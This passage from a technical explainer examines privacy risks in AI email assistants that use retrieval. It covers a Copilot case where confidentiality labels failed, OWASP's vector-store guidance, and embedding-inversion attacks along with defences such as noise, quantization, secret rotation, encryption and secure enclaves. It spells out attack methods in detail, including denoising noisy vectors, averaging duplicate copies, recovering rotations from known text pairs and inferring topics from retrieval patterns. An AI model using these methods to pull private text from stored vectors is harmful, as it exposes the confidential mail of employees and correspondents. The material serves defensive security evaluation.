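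According to Intelligibberish, Microsoft says nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, because people can normally open their own sent mail. The rule about labels failed, but the permission filter still worked. If Marsh had asked Copilot about Leeds, it could have summarised her own email to her, but her colleagues in Leeds would have learned nothing.

Intelligibberish fairly objects that this misses the purpose of the labels. A firm may want certain emails kept away from an AI system no matter who is asking, perhaps because a summary can end up in a document or chat log that more people can read. The case shows that a firm can't rely on a label to protect text the assistant can still reach. Leaving Marsh's email out of the index would have protected it even while the rule was broken. The case is not evidence, however, that Copilot showed employees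 each other's mail.

A rule that correctly blocks a message's content can still reveal that the message exists. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* describes how its writer sent a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. Microsoft has also announced a standard message to inform users that a policy has restricted access to some content. These hints do little harm in Copilot, whose users could open the emails themselves. In a system that searches everyone's mail and filters afterwards, Nair would learn from the same message that the closure plan exists.

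### How far researchers have tested these measures

Bodea and colleagues scored the protections that their 72 papers propose. Relevance measures how much attention a protection received, and maturity measures how thoroughly the papers tested and documented it:

relevance = 2 × (papers that implement it or give it a section) + 1 × (papers that discuss it) + 0.5 × (papers that only mention it)

maturity = (share with public code + share tested on more than one dataset + share that discuss running costs) / 3

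They then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

| Protection | Papers | Relevance | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymising stored documents | 10 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Access control for vector databases | 8 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Synthetic data in vector databases | 1 | 0.12 | 0.67 |

Each maturity score is the share of criteria that the papers on a method met. The ten papers on anonymisation met the three criteria seven times out of a possible 30, which gives a score of 0.23. The eight papers on access control met them four times out of 24. The only paper on synthetic data met two of the three, so that method has the highest maturity in the table on very little evidence.

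None of the criteria measures whether the protection worked. A paper with public code and two datasets would get the same score whether it showed that a method works or fails. Access control is also long-established in ordinary databases, so its score of 0.17 reflects how little RAG researchers have tested it and is no reason to avoid it. The search for papers ended in July 2025 and included preprints only if they were more than a year old, so the scores leave out much recent work.

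In their review, Bodea and colleagues found that most papers on protecting stored documents deal with hiding personal details from users, and far fewer with employees who can see too much. They found no experiments that applied several protections in sequence, and none on how anonymisation could support access control. Combining redaction with a permission filter is reasonable, but a firm that does so will have to measure the combined effect itself.

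### OWASP's advice

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, includes vector and embedding weaknesses in its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the entry moved from eighth place to ninth with its scope unchanged. In the previous edition's entry, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, the advice has four parts:

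1. **Permissions.** Use a vector database that enforces detailed permissions, and strictly separate the data of different groups of users.
2. **Sources.** Accept data only from trusted and verified sources, and regularly check the database for hidden instructions and tampering.
3. **Combined data.** Review datasets after merging them, and classify their contents so that access levels stay correct.
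4. **Logs.** Keep detailed, unalterable records of what the system retrieves, and respond quickly to suspicious activity.

The first and third parts would address most of the permission failures described above. The second is hard to apply to email because anyone can email a firm. The entry lists embedding inversion as a risk, but none of its four measures changes what a stolen vector reveals. A firm that follows the advice still needs to leave its most sensitive mail out of the index or redact it.

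A log that can't be altered and contains the full text of retrieved chunks is a permanent second copy of that text, outside the permission filter. It is safer to log who made each query, when, and the IDs of the chunks returned. These records are enough to spot an account being used to retrieve the archive piece by piece, and an investigator with the right permissions can use the IDs to look up the text.

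## Adding noise to vectors or transforming them

Redaction and permission filters leave most emails in the index, and search still needs their vectors. An attacker relies on the same similarity that makes search work. A protection that preserves 98% of search quality for Okafor preserves about as much for a thief who searches the stolen vectors, unless forming a usable query requires a secret the thief lacks.

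Altering vectors can still destroy fine detail that inversion needs but search doesn't. How well this works depends on the attacker. Someone who knows how the firm alters its vectors can alter the vectors of millions of public texts in the same way and train a new inverter on them. Many published tests don't cover this attack because they use an inverter trained only on unaltered vectors.

### How noise changes a vector

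The simplest method adds a small random amount to each number in a vector:

e′ = e + σz

Here e is the original vector, z is a list of independent draws from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, and σ sets the amount of noise. With 768 numbers, the noise has a length of about σ√768. It is almost perpendicular to the original, so for a vector of length 1 the cosine similarity between the noisy and original versions is about

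1 / √(1 + 768σ²)

At σ = 0.01, the noise is 0.28 times as long as the original vector, and the cosine similarity between the noisy and original vectors is 0.96. At σ = 0.1, the noise is 2.8 times as long as the original vector and the similarity falls to 0.34.

Noise with σ = 0.01 affects search less than the length of the noise vector suggests. For a question vector q of length 1, the dot product becomes q · e + σ(q · z), where q · z is a single draw from the standard normal distribution. Most of the noise points in directions that don't affect the score, so the score typically changes by only about 0.01. In an archive of 3 million chunks, the largest increase for an unrelated chunk is about 5σ, or 0.05. At σ = 0.1, that increase is 0.5, which is enough to rank the chunk above many relevant emails.

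Morris and colleagues measured both effects with GTR-base and 32-token texts. They scored search quality with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Noise (σ) | Similarity to original (calculated) | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Vec2text (BLEU, 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
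| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At a noise level of 0.01, search lost 2% of its quality and vec2text lost 87% of its score. Seputis and colleagues found the same pattern on five collections. But the loss in search quality varies. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured a loss of 5% at 0.01 and 15% at 0.02 on a collection of scientific abstracts.

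The right value of σ also depends on the embedding model. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) added noise with σ = 0.01 and measured a similarity of 0.966 for GTE-base, which is close to the calculated value, but 0.918 for GTR-base. The lower figure would fit vectors with a length of about 0.64 instead of 1, so a firm should measure the length of its own vectors before copying a published σ.

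### Attackers who allow for the noise

Adding noise to stored vectors disrupts vec2text's corrector, which revises a guess at the text using the difference between the guess's vector and the stolen one. Once the guess is nearly right, most of that difference is noise, which the corrector was not trained on. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only an inverter trained on clean vectors, and that training it with noise might help.

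ZSinvert relies only on similarity to the stolen vector, and noise of 0.01 affects that similarity as little as it affects search. Zhang and colleagues report that at this noise level, the word overlap (F1) between the recovered text and the original was still about 50 to 60 out of 100. At 0.1 it was about 30 to 38, though much of that overlap may be common words.

Wang and colleagues found ZSinvert far weaker at a noise level of 0.01, with an F1 of 15 on GTR-base and 12 on GTE-base. They don't report its score on clean vectors in the same set-up, so the noise may not have caused the failure. The two results leave it unclear how robust ZSinvert is to noise.

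Retraining vec2text on noisy vectors helps only a little. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, had already found this approach largely insufficient. Wang and colleagues then built a stronger attack by removing some of the noise first:

1. **Denoiser.** A network h learns to move noisy vectors back towards the clean ones without ever seeing a clean one.
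2. **Inverter.** A second model learns to write out texts from the denoised vectors. The training collection had up to 7 million texts.
3. **Joint training.** The two models then train together, so that the denoiser preserves the details the inverter needs.
4. **Corrector.** A third model revises each guess as in vec2text, but compares denoised vectors.

The first step relies on a result from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate. For a noisy vector y with d numbers, the denoiser minimizes

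‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

The term div h(y) measures how closely the output follows small changes in the input. The first term penalizes large changes to the vector, and the second penalizes copying the noise. Averaged over the noise, the expression equals the squared distance between the denoised vector and the clean one, so the attacker can reduce that distance without knowing the clean vector.

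The table gives BLEU scores for texts of up to 32 tokens from the same sources as the training data.

| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2text, no noise | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| Vec2text trained on clean vectors, noise 0.01 | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| Vec2text trained on noisy vectors, noise 0.01 | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| Attack with denoising, noise 0.01 | 48.8 | 31.5 |

With denoising, the attack reached 78% of its noise-free score on GTR-base and 72% on GTE-base. It also worked on text from sources outside its training data, scoring 49 on medical exam questions, compared with 67 without noise. It scored only 8 on news articles, but those are longer, and vec2text scored only 10 on them without noise.

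More noise did not stop the attack either. At a noise level of 0.02, the attack trained for 0.01 still scored 40 on GTR-base. Varying the noise from one vector to the next would probably achieve little, because the score hardly changed between noise levels of 0.005 and 0.015.

These figures may understate the risk to an email archive. Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker gets noisy vectors even for his or her own texts, which makes correction harder because the difference between two vectors contains two sets of noise. But if the firm uses a public embedding model, a thief can compute clean vectors for any text, add noise to them and train a denoiser on the matched pairs.

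Email has a further weakness, because archives contain so many copies. If the firm stores the same chunk m times with fresh noise each time, a thief can average the copies and reduce the noise:

similarity = 1 / √(1 + 768σ²/m)

With four copies, the similarity to the clean vector rises from 0.96 to 0.99. A backup made before the firm rebuilt its index could provide another copy. The firm can limit this by removing duplicates and generating the noise from a secret key and the chunk's text, so identical chunks always get the same noise. Near-copies, such as a forwarded message with one added line, would still get different noise.

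### What differential privacy would require

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists noise based on differential privacy among the defenses for RAG. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn from a published result, whatever method they use. Let M be the procedure that turns a text into a noisy vector. M satisfies the limit if, for any two texts x and x′ and any set S of possible vectors,

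P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ

The privacy parameter ε controls how much the vector can reveal, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, seeing the vector can multiply a thief's odds that an email is one text rather than another by at most e^ε. If the thief initially thinks the email is equally likely to dismiss Reyes or promote him, the vector can raise the probability of the right answer to at most 73% at ε = 1. At ε = 10, the limit is 99.995%, so the guarantee gives almost no protection.

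A standard formula gives enough Gaussian noise for a chosen ε of up to 1:

σ = D × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

D is the greatest possible distance between two clean vectors, which is 2 for vectors of length 1. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise level σ is about 9.7. Morris and colleagues found that search had already collapsed at a noise level of 0.1, about a hundredth of that. Search still works at 0.01, but that noise level corresponds to an ε of more than 20,000.

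Better-designed noise can't resolve this conflict. The definition applies to any two texts, including a dismissal letter and a request for a projector. If their noisy vectors are nearly indistinguishable, search can't tell them apart either.

Metric differential privacy relaxes the standard definition by replacing ε with ε times the distance between the two clean vectors. It protects similar texts more strongly than unrelated ones, which suits search better. Wang and colleagues cite Bollegala and colleagues' 2025 mechanism of this kind for sentence embeddings.

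The guarantee is still weak at the noise level search tolerates. The usual noise for this version has an average length of 768/ε, so keeping it to 0.28 requires an ε of about 2,700. The two settlement letters discussed earlier, which offered £18,000 and £18,500, had vectors with a similarity of 0.9997, or a distance of about 0.024. Even for those two letters, the guarantee would allow a noisy vector to change the odds that it came from one rather than the other by a factor of about e^66.

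These are worst-case limits, and a thief may learn less in practice. For a thief choosing between two known texts that are equally likely, the chance of picking the wrong one after Gaussian noise is

Φ(−D / 2σ)

where D is now the distance between those two clean vectors and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Similarity of the two texts' vectors | Wrong choice at σ = 0.01 | Wrong choice at σ = 0.1 |
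|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Almost never | 1% |
| 0.99 | Almost never | 24% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 41% |
| 0.9999 | 24% | 47% |

Noise of 0.01 can make letters that differ only in a sum of money harder to tell apart, which makes the guess-checking attack less reliable. It won't hide whether a letter dismisses or promotes someone if the two versions have a similarity of 0.99 or less. Noise of 0.1 ruins search among millions of chunks, but a thief choosing between two clearly different candidate texts would still pick the right one 99% of the time.

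### Storing fewer or coarser numbers

A firm can also shorten its vectors, for example by keeping 256 of the 768 numbers, or store each number less precisely. Both save space, but neither involves a secret. If T is the alteration and φ the embedding model, the attacker looks for the text x that maximizes

cos(T(φ(x)), T(e))

From the attacker's point of view, T and φ together are just another embedding model, and the attacker can train an inverter for it.

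Shrinking vectors doesn't rule out exact recovery of the text. A 32-token text needs only about 60 bytes, and a vector of 768 numbers takes up 96 bytes even when each number is stored as one bit. Shortening vectors may still discard wording that search doesn't need, but a firm would have to test this on its own model, using an inverter retrained on the shortened vectors.

Seputis and colleagues tested quantization to 8 bits per number, a quarter of the usual size. They scaled each vector so that its largest number became 127, rounded all its numbers to whole numbers, then reversed the scaling and attacked the resulting vector with vec2text.

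| Collection | Search before | Search after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora (short questions) | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| SciFact (scientific abstracts) | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

On average, search kept more than 99% of its quality while BLEU fell from 51 to 21. The protection was weakest for Quora's short questions, which are closest in length to a two-line email.

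Rounding lowers vec2text's score surprisingly far for such a small change. In a vector of length 1 whose largest number is 0.15, rounding moves the vector by only about 0.01. Adding noise of 0.001 to each number moves it nearly three times as far, but lowered vec2text's score by only a tenth in Morris and colleagues' test. A few unusually large numbers in GTR-base's vectors would make the rounding coarser and might explain part of the difference.

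Seputis and colleagues did not retrain the inverter, and they warn that an attacker who did might recover some of the lost detail. The denoising attack suggests that retraining would work, since it was effective against much larger changes. Many firms already use quantization to save space, and they should treat any privacy benefit as temporary.

### Secret scaling and secret rotation

The firm can transform its vectors using a secret that a thief can't simply copy from public software. Feng and colleagues describe a defense by Zhuang and colleagues that multiplies every vector by the same secret number. Search still works because the multiplication doesn't change the vectors' directions.

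Rescaling each vector to length 1 undoes the defense. If the secret number is 7, the dismissal chunk from the earlier example changes from (1, 2, 2) to (7, 14, 14), which has length 21. Dividing by 21 gives (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), exactly what the thief would get by dividing the original by its own length of 3. In general, for any positive c,

ce / ‖ce‖ = e / ‖e‖

Many embedding models produce vectors of length 1, so a thief can undo secret scaling exactly by restoring that length. For other models, the thief loses only the original length and can train an inverter on rescaled vectors. Feng and colleagues therefore treat secret scaling as equivalent to no defense.

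Secret rotation is harder to undo. The firm multiplies every stored vector and every question by a secret matrix R, which turns them all in the same way and leaves lengths and angles unchanged:

(Rq) · (Re) = q · e

For instance, a rotation might turn (a, b, c) into (b, −a, c). The question (2, 1, 2) becomes (1, −2, 2) and the dismissal chunk becomes (2, −1, 2), but their similarity is still 8/9. A thief who doesn't know R can't embed a phrase and compare it with the stolen vectors, even after rescaling them to length 1.

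Known texts do help. Let the rows of E be the ordinary vectors of texts the thief knows, and the rows of Y their rotated versions from the database. The thief looks for the rotation Q that brings EQ closest to Y. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, provides it:

EᵀY = UΣVᵀ, so Q = UVᵀ

This recovers the rotation exactly with 768 sufficiently varied pairs. Kurilenko's attack would need only about 384, which an outsider could create by sending the firm 128 emails of three chunks each.

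A thief without paired examples might still succeed on a large archive by using mini-vec2vec. Rotated vectors from a known model should be no harder to match than vectors from a different model, because rotation leaves the similarities between vectors unchanged, though this is an inference and not a result from tests on email.

Rotation also preserves every similarity between stored emails, so a thief can find copies and group messages by subject without undoing the rotation. It is a reasonable extra measure if the firm keeps R away from the database and its backups, but the firm should assume that someone who has corresponded with it can work out R.

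### Defenses trained against an inverter

Some newer defenses use training to decide how to alter the vectors. A network T alters them while an inverter A tries to recover the text. Ideally, the designer would solve

min over T of [ max over A of R(A, T) + λL(T) ]

R(A, T) is the amount of text that inverter A recovers, L(T) is the damage to search, and λ sets their relative importance. The maximum over A is the difficult part because it covers every inverter an attacker might build, and training can use only a few of them.

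*TextCrafter* (2025), which uses optimization to calibrate the noise, sets out the aims as conditions on a protected vector f′:

- **Privacy:** Sim(x, A(f′)) ≤ τ − Δ. The text that decoder A reconstructs must score at least Δ below τ, the similarity to the original text x at which an attack counts as successful.
- **Usefulness:** ‖f′ − f‖ ≤ ε, and the application's results must stay the same. The protected vector must remain within a chosen distance ε of the original vector f. This ε is unrelated to the privacy parameter above.

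The strength of the privacy condition depends on the strength of the decoder A. Attackers who can obtain protected vectors for their own texts can train another decoder, and a defense that works against A may not work against the new one. Vec2text failed on noisy vectors, but the denoising attack later succeeded, which shows that testing against one inverter can be misleading.

Feng and colleagues replace each document's vector with the vectors of ten "shadow queries", which are questions or phrases that someone might use to find the document. A language model writes the queries. For Marsh's email, one might be "When does Daniel Reyes's contract end?" The database stores only the queries' vectors, in random order, and a separate table links them to the documents.

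The test covered ten collections, with documents cut to 32 tokens and 100 searches per collection. Average search quality fell by about 4%, from 0.431 to 0.415. The change ranged from a fall of 0.075 on ArguAna to a rise of 0.038 on SciFact. Vec2text's average Rouge-1, which measures the words shared by the recovered and original text on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 91 to 27. With noise of 0.01 instead, it was 40.

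Feng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defense. For each stolen vector, this attacker picks the nine most similar ones, inverts all ten and asks the same language model to piece the document together. The average score rose to 34, and to 45 on the worst collection.

However, the attacker did not retrain the inverter, which had been trained on 32-token passages rather than short questions. Even without a defense, it scored only 69 on Quora's questions, compared with 85 or more elsewhere. Yet a version of vec2text trained for an OpenAI model recovered such questions almost perfectly. An inverter trained on generated shadow queries would probably recover much more.

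A thief who recovers "When does Daniel Reyes's contract end?" has learned the most sensitive fact in Marsh's email, even if the score for shared words is low. Across the collections, the shadow queries for a document together contained 48% to 80% of its words. The method also stores ten vectors per chunk, so the million-email archive would grow from 18 GB to 184 GB.

### Comparing the methods

Before relying on any of these methods, a firm can test it against an attacker who retrains on the altered vectors. The firm applies the method to embeddings of a few million public texts, trains an inverter on the results and tries the inverter on vectors from invented emails. Training would cost about $300 at the rates Elaasar and Lopes reported. The firm should count recovered facts as well as words, and check whether a search for a sensitive topic still finds the right vectors.

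The scores in the table come from different texts, so each can be compared only with the score for unprotected vectors beside it. The entries for differential privacy, scaling and rotation are derived mathematically.

| Method | Search quality kept | Inversion remaining | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.01 | 98% | BLEU 49 (63 unprotected) | Retrained, with denoising |
| Noise of 0.02 | 85% on one collection | BLEU 40 (63 unprotected) | Denoising attack trained for noise of 0.01 |
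| Noise of 0.1 | Under 1% | F1 of about 30 to 38 | ZSinvert |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | Practically none | Very little | None needed, since the limit covers every attack |
| Shortened vectors | Depends on the model | Uncertain | No comparable result |
| 8 bits per number | Over 99% | BLEU 21 (51 unprotected) | Vec2text, not retrained |
| Secret scaling | 100% | Same as unprotected | Rescaling to length 1 |
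| Secret rotation | 100% | Same as unprotected once the attacker finds the rotation | Alignment from known pairs |
| Shadow queries | 96% | Rouge-1 of 34 (91 unprotected) | Attacker knows the defense but doesn't retrain the inverter |

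## Encrypting vectors and hiding queries

Most database hosts encrypt their customers' vectors, but usually only on disk and in transit. Disk encryption scrambles records as the server writes them and unscrambles them as it reads them back. It prevents a thief from reading a stolen backup, provided the key isn't in the backup too. Encryption in transit stops someone on the network from reading what passes between Okafor's computer and the server.

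Neither covers the search itself. The server needs the actual numbers to calculate similarity, so it decrypts the stored vectors into memory and holds the question's vector there too. *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a privacy breach for both the person asking and the owner of the documents. An administrator or intruder who controls the running server can read everything, and so can anyone with a login. Disk encryption would not have protected the open Chroma databases.

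A firm can keep vectors hidden during the search by using encryption that preserves distances, having the server calculate on encrypted numbers, or running the search in protected memory. All three methods require the firm to run its own embedding model or trust whoever does, because an outside provider receives every chunk and question as text. With either kind of encryption, the key is stored in the firm's own application, so an intruder there can decrypt everything.

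### Encryption that preserves distances

Fuchsbauer, Ghosal, Hauke and O'Neill designed a scheme called scale-and-perturb. It turns a vector e into

e′ = s(e + u)

where s is a secret number and u is a fresh random vector with a length of at most β/4. The firm encrypts questions the same way. Each end of a distance can move by at most sβ/4, so a true distance d ends up between s(d − β/2) and s(d + β/2). The server therefore ranks two emails correctly whenever their distances from the question differ by more than β.

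In the earlier three-number example, with all vectors scaled to length 1, the question lies 0.47 from the dismissal chunk and 1.05 from the projector chunk. With s = 1,000 and β = 0.5, the encrypted distance is at most 721 for the dismissal chunk and at least 804 for the projector chunk, so the dismissal chunk still ranks first. With β = 1, the ranges overlap and the order could change.

The server can use its normal search methods. *Privacy-Preserving Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High-Dimensional Data* (2025) combines encryption of this type with HNSW, a common index that follows links between nearby vectors. Kermarrec and colleagues found that searching 8.8 million web passages took no longer with encryption than without it. However, the encryption makes the search less accurate as β increases. The search found 93% of the ten true nearest passages at β = 0, 82% at β = 0.5 and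 70% at β = 1.

This protection is weaker than encryption normally provides, because a thief can undo the secret scaling by restoring the vectors' usual length, leaving only the noise. With 768 numbers per vector, β = 1 corresponds to Gaussian noise of about 0.009 per number, close to the 0.01 at which the denoising attack kept more than 70% of its noise-free score. At β = 0, the scheme adds no noise, so the thief only has to undo the scaling.

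IronCore Labs, which sells vector encryption, also uses the key to shuffle the order of the numbers in each vector, as Frederickson explains in *There and Back Again*. An inverter trained on ordinary vectors then produces nonsense. But shuffling is a type of rotation, so a thief who knows some of the original texts can undo it.

Frederickson also considers an attacker who trains an inverter on texts paired with their encrypted vectors, and reports that it reconstructs "I live in Hawaii" as "I am in Florida". He concludes that such an attacker couldn't train an effective inverter. One example is weak evidence for that, and the output still reveals that the sentence is about which state someone lives in. He acknowledges that a smaller β leaks more, so a firm considering such a product should ask which value it uses and how many correct results the search loses.

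### What the host can learn from watching searches

A host can use the distances between encrypted vectors to see which emails are near-copies and which form a group, without decrypting them. According to Kermarrec and colleagues, a host that knows or guesses the embedding model can also label the groups with topics by matching them against embeddings of public text. Repeated questions reveal more because the firm adds fresh noise each time, and averaging 25 encryptions of the same question reduces the noise to a fifth.

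*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) presents CAPRISE, a scheme designed to hide the distances between stored vectors while still allowing them to be compared with a question's vector. CAPRISE also adds noise to the question's vector. It encrypts 2,339 vectors per second, so 3 million chunks would take about 21 minutes.

Hiding distances still leaves the list of records that each search returns. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, showed how much a host can infer from record IDs alone. Their attack links two records according to how often the same questions return both:

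W = (questions that return both) / (questions that return either)

If three questions return Marsh's email, three return a letter from the solicitors, and two of those questions return both, then four different questions return at least one of them, and W is 2/4 = 0.5. Records about the same subject tend to have strong links. The attacker then needs the categories of only a few records and can spread them along the links to label the rest.

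The researchers gave the attacker the categories of 1% of records and 2,000 observed searches. They ran the attack on ordinary search and on Quiver, a vector database with distance-preserving encryption.

| Collection | Categories | Always guessing the largest category | Attack, no encryption | Attack, encrypted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 4 | 45% | 84% | 84% |
| Questions from Yahoo Answers | 10 | 32% | 65% | 65% |
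| Medical exam questions | 21 | 10% | 47% | 47% |

Encryption made almost no difference to the attack, even though the noise (β = 1.6) made the search miss about a quarter of the correct results. The attack also inferred the category of 87% of the searches on news. Given the categories of only 0.1% of the news records, about 52 articles, it still labelled 82% of the others correctly.

These are broad categories, so the host would learn that a record concerns personnel matters but not that Reyes is leaving. Each search also returned 100 records, many more than a typical email assistant retrieves, and the attack was less accurate when searches returned fewer. When the attack had no known records and used only estimates of how common each category is, it was 67% accurate on news but less accurate on the medical questions than always guessing the largest category.

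Replacing the IDs with permanent code names doesn't help, because the host can still recognise each record when it reappears. Changing the code names regularly weakened the attack considerably, but Zhang, He and colleagues assumed that the host couldn't link old code names to new ones.

### Computing one encrypted dot product

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the key holder can read. Paillier encryption, a limited form, can compute the dot product of an encrypted question vector and an unencrypted chunk vector. Real keys have hundreds of digits, but the steps also work with small numbers. In this example, the question vector is (2, 1, 2) and the dismissal chunk's vector is (1, 2, 2).

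1. **Key.** Okafor's program chooses two secret primes, 5 and 7, and publishes their product, 35. Every calculation on encrypted numbers keeps only the remainder after division by 35², or 1,225.
2. **Encryption.** To encrypt a number m, the program picks a random number r and calculates (1 + 35m) × r³⁵. With r = 2, 3 and 4, the question becomes 53, 1,027 and 954. The two 2s in the question look different, so the server can't tell that they're equal.
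3. **Search.** The server raises each encrypted number to the power of the matching number in the chunk and multiplies the results. The remainder of 53¹ × 1,027² × 954² is 967.
4. **Decryption.** Okafor's program raises 967 to the power of 12, the smallest number divisible by both 5 − 1 and 7 − 1, and gets a remainder of 911. It calculates (911 − 1) / 35 = 26 and multiplies by 3, because 3 × 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 35. The result is 78, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 35.

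The ordinary dot product is also 8. The method works because multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. The server handles the 2, 1, 2 and the 8 only in encrypted form. For real embeddings, the program first converts the decimals to whole numbers.

This hides the question but not the archive, since the server needs the chunk's vector unencrypted. That suits a clinician searching a provider's database, as in *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026). A firm that wants to hide its own emails must also encrypt the stored vectors, and the server then has to multiply encrypted numbers together.

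Fully homomorphic encryption can let a server compute on vectors without decrypting them. In *PRAG* (2026), the client encrypts every vector before uploading it, and the server calculates dot products on the encrypted vectors using the CKKS scheme. Too many multiplications make the results unreliable, so designers try to use as few as possible.

### Speed and size of current systems

Kermarrec and colleagues compared four schemes on one server with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. EMVP and BNTM encrypt both the question and the stored vectors, using methods designed for this kind of calculation. BNTM can also detect a server that returns false results. The table covers 8.8 million passages, with settings that find about 90% of the true nearest ones, except for Tiptoe, whose speed is estimated from a smaller test.

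| Scheme | What the host can still see | Questions per second | Vector storage | Reply per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 49 | 27 GB | 80 bytes |
| Scale-and-perturb | Approximate distances and matching records | 53 | 54 GB | 80 bytes |
| EMVP | Which groups of vectors each question searches | 12 | 91 GB | 126 MB |
| BNTM | Which groups of vectors each question searches | 1.1 | 72 GB | 1.6 MB |
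| Tiptoe | The stored vectors, but nothing about the question | 0.02 | Not comparable | 74 KB |

Kermarrec and colleagues tested encrypted search with the client and the server on one machine, so their times leave out the network. EMVP answered twelve questions per second in this setup, which seems to support their conclusion that encrypted search is practical. But its 126 MB reply would take ten seconds to arrive over a connection of 100 megabits per second. BNTM takes longer to compute but would probably answer sooner over such a connection.

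The choice matters less for a small archive. With 100,000 passages, about as many as ten average Enron mailboxes produce, the median time was 3 milliseconds without encryption, 10 with EMVP, 44 with BNTM and 528 with Tiptoe. Tiptoe found only 28% of the true nearest passages. It was built for web search, where the search engine already has the pages, so it would not hide an email archive from its host.

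The largest test covered 1.39 billion image vectors. *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU* (Isozaki, Bratina and Kim, 2026) describes a search in rounds, so that the server doesn't have to score every vector. The server first scores about 1,000 group centres under encryption, and the client decrypts the scores and chooses 16 groups. The server then scores about 18,000 smaller groups within these, the client chooses 32 or 64, and the server scores the vectors in them.

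A search took between 1.8 and 6.1 seconds, excluding decryption and network time. The right image was in the top ten results 78% of the time at the faster setting and 90% at the slower one. Each encrypted vector takes up about 51 KB at the faster setting, or 71 TB for the whole collection. The 3 million chunks of a million-email archive would need about 154 GB at the faster setting and twice that at the slower one, instead of 18 GB. The tests used images, so a firm would have to check how well the method finds emails.

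Other recent systems reduce the work by encrypting only the last stage. In *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026), the user's computer sends a coarse code, which the document owner uses to draw up a shortlist, and the server scores only the shortlist under encryption. This takes 0.12 to 0.57 seconds with 500 to 3,000 candidates, compared with 9 milliseconds for a plain search. Users would hardly notice the delay, because the language model brings the total time for an answer to almost 6 seconds. In contrast, *GoldenRetriever* (2026) tested encrypted retrieval on no more than 1,000 candidate documents because of the computation required, which is too few to show that the method could search a mail archive.

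### Searching inside secure hardware

Some processors can set aside protected memory, called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave, that the rest of the machine can't read. The server decrypts the vectors and questions only inside this memory. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program running there, so the firm can check the program before sending its key. This is much faster than homomorphic encryption because the server calculates with unencrypted numbers.

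Large indexes are usually stored on disks outside the enclave, where the host can see which parts the program reads even if the contents are encrypted. Rathee, Watson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Onyx* that this is a particular problem for email, because an attacker can send messages designed to produce a recognisable pattern of reads when a search retrieves them.

Onyx hides the access pattern with oblivious RAM. It stores encrypted blocks in a tree and assigns each one to a random path. To read a block, the program reads one item from every point on the path, most of them dummies, and then moves the block to a new random path, so the host sees only a series of random paths.

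Onyx searched 20 million vectors of 3 KB each, answering about 70 queries per second with a delay of 12 milliseconds and finding 90% of the true top ten. It needed one virtual processor, 4 GB of memory and a single slice of disk. Rathee and colleagues report 8 million queries per dollar, so running it at full load for a month would cost about $23. Compass, which hides access patterns without secure hardware, takes more than a second per query and answers about 100 queries per dollar. The vectors of a million-email archive take up only 18 GB, so a firm could also keep them all in protected memory and avoid the disk problem.

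This protection depends entirely on the processor. Rathee and colleagues exclude from their scope physical attacks on the hardware and attacks that infer secrets from timing or cache use. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published a physical attack called TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack uses equipment costing under $1,000 and can extract secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, including the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with the signing keys could run the firm's software unprotected while the attestation still looked valid.

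TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must also compromise the core of the operating system. Most outsiders can't meet those conditions, but the hosting company has physical access and usually controls the operating system. Secure hardware therefore protects well against a remote intruder or a curious administrator, but less well against a malicious hosting company.

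### Hiding the question

A question can reveal as much as an email. If Okafor asks "When does Daniel Reyes leave?", the host can reconstruct the question from its vector, and short questions are the easiest texts to recover. A week of questions about redundancy pay and the Leeds lease would reveal the closure plan even if the host couldn't read any stored email. Kermarrec and colleagues give the example of a host learning which symptoms clinicians look up.

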